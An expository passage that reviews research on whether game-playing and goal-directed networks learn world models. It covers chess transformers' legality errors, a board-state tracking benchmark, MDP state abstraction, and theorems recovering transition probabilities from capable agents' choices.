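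Networks trained on random games make most of their illegal moves with the king, while those trained to predict the moves in large sets of skilled games make most of theirs with pawns. Whether a king can move to a square depends on every enemy piece that might attack that square, and random play exposes kings to attack far more often than skilled play does.

### Networks that see or report the board

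An illegal move can come from losing track of the pieces or from not knowing the rules. Showing a network the board removes the first cause. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network with 270 million weights on about 525 million positions, each labelled only with Stockfish's top move. The network received the full state as text, without a list of legal moves.

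The network's top move was legal in every familiar test position. The researchers had removed from training every position with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three white queens, but the network still chose a legal move in 97.2 per cent of these. It also did so in 96.5 per cent of starting positions with the back row shuffled, and in 90.2 per cent of artificial boards with up to 15 white knights.

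A network can therefore learn a good deal about legality from the best move alone. Mészáros and colleagues checked only the top move, though, so the qualification about favourites applies here too. Even with 97 per cent legal moves, about three-quarters of games would contain an illegal move within 45 replies, if each reply had a 3 per cent chance of error. So unfamiliar positions cause mistakes even when a network is given the board, and the Lichess network's failures after random openings needn't mean that it had lost track of the pieces.

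The benchmark *Chess-World-Model* tests whether networks can track the full state of a game, without having them predict moves. The networks receive 10 million human games and, after every move, must output the contents of all 64 squares, the side to move, the castling and en passant rights, and two move counters. An answer is correct only if every part is right. The table shows the range of results across four designs (a transformer and three recurrent networks) at the largest size, about 40 million weights.

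| Test games | Average length | States exactly right | Games right throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 69 moves | 99.95–99.99% | 99.0–99.8% |
| Random, cut to human lengths | 69 moves | 96.6–99.0% | 74–89% |
| Random, full length | 328 moves | 61–81% | 4–11% |

Accuracy is still at least 99.93 per cent on move sequences that never occur in the training games, so the high scores on human games don't come from memorised openings. But the transformer gets 2.6 per cent of states wrong on random games, compared with 0.04 per cent on human games of the same length. Smaller networks show a wider gap. With about 8 million weights, the transformer gets 74 per cent of states right on human games and 39 per cent on the shortened random ones.

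The most natural explanation is that human games permit shortcuts. Certain pieces usually stand on certain squares, so a network can guess what it hasn't tracked exactly, but random play breaks these patterns. The largest networks still get almost every state right in random games of human length, so a network can learn most of the rules for updating a board from human games alone.

Accuracy falls on full-length random games partly because of errors in the two move counters. With the counters ignored, the largest networks get between 81 and 92 per cent of these states right. Human games rarely reach such high move numbers, so the networks have had little training on them. One recurrent design ranks second on the shortened random games but last on the full-length ones, mainly because of counter errors.

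*Chess-World-Model* measures how well state tracking learned on human games carries over to random ones. Its networks must output the same state whoever is playing, so its results don't show whether predicting random *moves* requires knowing more of the board. Some of the drop on random games may occur because random positions are harder for any network, however it was trained. Training the same designs on 10 million random games and testing them on both human and random games would show how much.

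## Agents skilled at many goals

Players of chess, Othello and Connect-4 mostly pursue one goal, to win. They can ignore anything that doesn't affect that goal, so their moves may reveal little about whatever they ignore. Agents that can pursue many goals can ignore much less, and their choices taken together can reveal how their whole world works.

### What one goal leaves out

In reinforcement learning, agents act in a world and receive rewards. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, classified the ways an agent can merge world states and treat them as one. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a world with rewards in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action.) They distinguish five kinds of merging by what each one preserves, with "value" meaning the total reward to expect from then on:

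- the model, meaning the rewards and the probabilities of moving between the merged groups
- the value of every action under every way of playing
- the value of every action if the agent plays perfectly afterwards
- the best action and its value
- the best action alone

A summary that preserves one item on the list also preserves every item below it, so a lower item never requires a finer summary than a higher one.

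Suppose a walker on the five-position row wants to reach position 5 and loses a point for every turn it starts elsewhere. The best action is R at positions 1 to 4 and S at position 5, so two groups of positions are enough to choose it. Preserving the value of the best action requires keeping all five positions separate, because a walker at position $x$ will lose $5-x$ more points even when it plays best.

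Preserving the model also requires keeping all five positions separate. Under the definition in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022), two states can share a group only if every action gives the same reward from both and the same probability of reaching each group. Position 4 needs its own group because R leads from there to 5. Position 3 then needs its own group because R leads from there to 4, and so on down the row.

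In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman describe a grid world in which the state variables an agent needs depend on what it must preserve. The state consists of two coordinates, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour. Preserving the value of every action under perfect play requires the colour and both coordinates. The best action and its value depend only on the coordinates, and the best action alone depends on just one of them. Walsh, Li and Littman warn that an agent that plans using only that one coordinate can produce a bad plan, even though the coordinate is enough to determine the best action in every state.

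A summary for acting can therefore be much coarser than a summary for predicting the world. But this supports the common argument less than it seems to. The walker needs only two groups because it can see its position on every turn. Someone predicting its moves from the history can't see its position, so they still need to distinguish all five positions, as with the earlier walker who never slipped.

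### Choices that reveal probabilities

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent's choices determine an approximate model of its world if the agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals. They assumed a world with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assumed that the agent sees the current state and has a deterministic policy, so the same history and goal always produce the same action.

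A simple goal is to bring about a certain state or action now, on the next turn or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, whose *depth* is the number of goals in it. An agent achieves a compound goal by completing any one of several sequences. The theorem assumes a *regret bound*, which means that for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. With $\delta = 0.1$, the agent succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as a perfect agent.

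To see how choices reveal a probability, suppose the floor at position 3 is slippery. Pressing R there moves the walker to position 4 with probability 0.3 and otherwise leaves it where it is. Pressing a direction into a wall also leaves it where it is, so every action is available everywhere. The walker's goal is to complete either of two plans:

- Press L first. Then press R at position 3 ten times in all, reaching position 4 at most $k$ times.
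- Press S first. Then press R at position 3 ten times in all, reaching position 4 more than $k$ times.

The walker has no deadline and can always get back to position 3, so it can be sure of completing the ten attempts, but it can't influence how many succeed. The only decision that matters is the first action, and the better choice depends on the probability of slipping.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ | Best first action |
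|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | S |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | S |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | S |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | L |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | L |

An observer who doesn't know the probability can pose these goals one after another and note where the agent switches. A perfect agent switches at $k = 3$, so the estimate is 0.3. An agent with $\delta = 0.5$ may choose the worse plan whenever its chance of success is at least half that of the better one. That allows either choice at $k = 2$ and $k = 3$, so the first L can come at $k = 2$, 3 or 4, giving an estimate of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

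Each attempt adds two simple goals, one for pressing R at position 3 and one for the result. With the first action, ten attempts have a depth of 21. Writing $P$ for the true probability and $\hat P$ for the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.3$, $n = 21$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the error bound is about 0.205. With 100 attempts ($n = 201$) and $\delta = 0.1$, it falls to 0.048. An agent with $\delta = 0.9$, which may succeed only a tenth as often as a perfect agent, would need 900 attempts for the same bound. The bound is less informative for rare events. If $P$ is 0.001, 100 attempts with $\delta = 0.1$ guarantee an error of at most 0.0033, which is more than three times the probability itself, so an agent can meet the regret bound without knowing that the event is possible.

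The result for large $\delta$ requires a deterministic agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, but only for $\delta$ below 1/2. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two plans always succeeds at least half as often as a perfect agent, even though its choices reveal nothing about the environment.

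Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The two plans above cover 1,024 possible orders of success and failure, but an observer can instead ask the agent to choose between one success and several failures in a row. One success has probability 0.3. Three failures have probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$, so a perfect agent prefers them to one success. Four have probability 0.240, so it prefers the success. These two choices place $P$ between 0.276 and 0.318, using goals of depth at most 9.

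### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem applies only to goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent whose goals concern only the next state doesn't need to know any of the transition probabilities. It only has to know which action is most likely to bring about the goal state. If all actions have the same effects, any choice is perfect, whatever the probabilities are.

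If such an agent presses R to reach position 4, we can still infer that R is at least as likely to work as L. But this ranking doesn't tell us how likely either action is to work, and each probability, taken alone, could be anything from 0 to 1.

This limitation doesn't carry over to networks that predict the next move, since exact next-move probabilities fix those of whole games too.

### Recovering a model from trained agents

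Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of experience. They gave the agents goals that compared runs of successes and failures, and used the agents' responses to estimate the transition probabilities. The table gives the mean error for some of the combinations.

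| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The method worked even though the agents broke the theorem's main assumption. At every depth and amount of experience, the agent failed completely at some goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) helps explain this by proving that low *average* regret over the test goals is enough to recover the probabilities with low average error, even from agents that randomize their choices.

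The agents in this experiment had a model from the start. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to plan, so the experiment doesn't show that pursuing goals makes an agent learn a model. The remaining error in the recovered models probably comes from those estimates. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries is off by about 0.032 on average, which is close to the recovered models' mean error of 0.031.

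The agents' experience also came from random actions. The experiment therefore supports the method for extracting a model from an agent, but it provides little evidence about whether skilled or random experience is better for teaching an agent a model.

### Knowing the rules without knowing the position

Board games fit parts of the theorem well. If one player controls both sides, each move has only one possible result, so every transition probability is 0 or 1 and the error bound is zero. One attempt then shows where a move leads. The theorem also requires that every state be reachable from every other. This fails within a single game of Othello, because discs never leave the board, but it can hold if a new game starts whenever one ends.

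The number of goals is a bigger obstacle. The proof uses about $n$ goals for each combination of state, action and result. For the 20-state world, that is about 20,000 goals with ten attempts each. Connect-4 has 4.5 trillion positions, and the theorem gives no way to infer the result of a move in one position from its result in another.

More importantly, the agent in the theorem sees the current state, so it only needs to know how the world changes. A network that reads move records must also work out the current position. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to learn about hidden parts of the world.

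Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds when the state is hidden, provided that the goals refer to the true state. But an agent doesn't have to track anything to achieve these goals. It must know the transition probabilities to choose the better plan, but after choosing a plan with its first action, it can press buttons at random until it happens to complete the required attempts. It needn't know where it is, or even whether it has achieved the goal.

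If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent may not even need to know the transition probabilities. Cifuentes notes that in a world where every state looks the same, an agent can be perfect at such goals without knowing how the states change.

### Goals that require memory

Nayebi's results for hidden states are closer to the problem of tracking a board. The agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. For example, it might bet on whether a tic-tac-toe game will end if X plays 3. That move ends the game after the history 1 5 2 9 but not after 1 2 5 9. An agent with the same memory after both histories must bet the same way, or with the same probabilities if it bets at random, so it can win only half of its bets on average.

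The loss is smaller when the outcomes are less certain. If "yes" wins with probability 0.75 after one history and 0.25 after the other, an agent that treats the two histories alike has an average regret of at least one-third. An agent with low regret must therefore have a memory that distinguishes histories with opposite best bets, as long as those bets come up often enough.

The right answer to an ordinary bet is "yes" whether the chance is 60 or 90 per cent, so the answer doesn't reveal the exact probability. Nayebi proves that perfect betting on every possible test can still leave the predictive state undetermined. Offering the agent a choice between the bet and lotteries with known odds does reveal the probability, because a perfect agent switches to the lottery once its odds are better.

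Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, reach a similar conclusion for agents that see their state but not which of several worlds they are in. Suppose L and R are swapped in some walks without warning. At position 4, the walker should press R in an ordinary walk and L in a swapped one, so a walker that does nearly as well as possible in both must remember which kind of walk it is in. It wouldn't need to remember this if one action were good enough in both. Recovering the transition probabilities from memory also requires assuming that the memory is good enough to predict how well each action would do on goals designed to test those probabilities.

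In both papers, memory can be any function of the history, including a complete copy, so a transformer can satisfy these theorems without encoding the whole board in one activation vector.

### Records of play with labelled goals

The theorem of Richens and colleagues is about what a player knows, while the common argument is about what someone needs to know to predict the player. The theorem can be applied to prediction if every record begins with the player's goal. If a network learned to predict the player's moves exactly for all the goals in the theorem, an observer could query the network instead of the player and recover the same transition probabilities. But every informative choice comes on the first move, before there is any history to track.

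Predicting moves toward a labelled, ordinary destination may not require much tracking either. Suppose the record gives a walker's start and destination, and the walker goes straight there and stays. Walks from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4 both consist of two moves right (RR) followed by stays (S), so a predictor needs only the remaining distance and direction. Predictors of shortest taxi routes to many destinations could use a similar shortcut.

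The shortcut fails if a new destination can arrive at any time. If the new destination is position 2, a walker already at 2 stays there and a walker at 3 moves left. For any two positions, some destination requires different moves, so an exact predictor must distinguish all five positions even if the walker never makes a mistake. If every position and every new destination is equally likely, a predictor with no information about the position loses 1.14 bits on the first move after a change, compared with only 0.17 bits per move in random play. However, if the walker always arrives before the destination changes, the predictor can tell the position from the previous label without counting.

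Even these records would look the same if the five positions were part of a longer row, because a walker heading for one of those positions never walks into a wall. The theorem's goals reveal the walls because they can require the walker to press L at position 1 and see where it ends up. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) concludes only that agents able to carry out language instructions must have *partial* world models, which cover the states and actions relevant to those instructions.

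In board games, varied goals could make a predictor track features that don't affect which moves are legal, just as choices based on disc colours do in Connect-4. An Othello player who wants to end the game with a disc on D4 cares who holds that square even when the disc's colour no longer affects which moves are legal. The player's moves can reveal this preference only while there is more than one legal move.

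Game archives rarely contain such labels. A chess player who needs only a draw to win a tournament may play differently from one who must win, but the list of moves doesn't show which goal the player had. A predictor then has to infer something about the player from the earlier moves as well as track the board, as it does when records mix strong and weak players.
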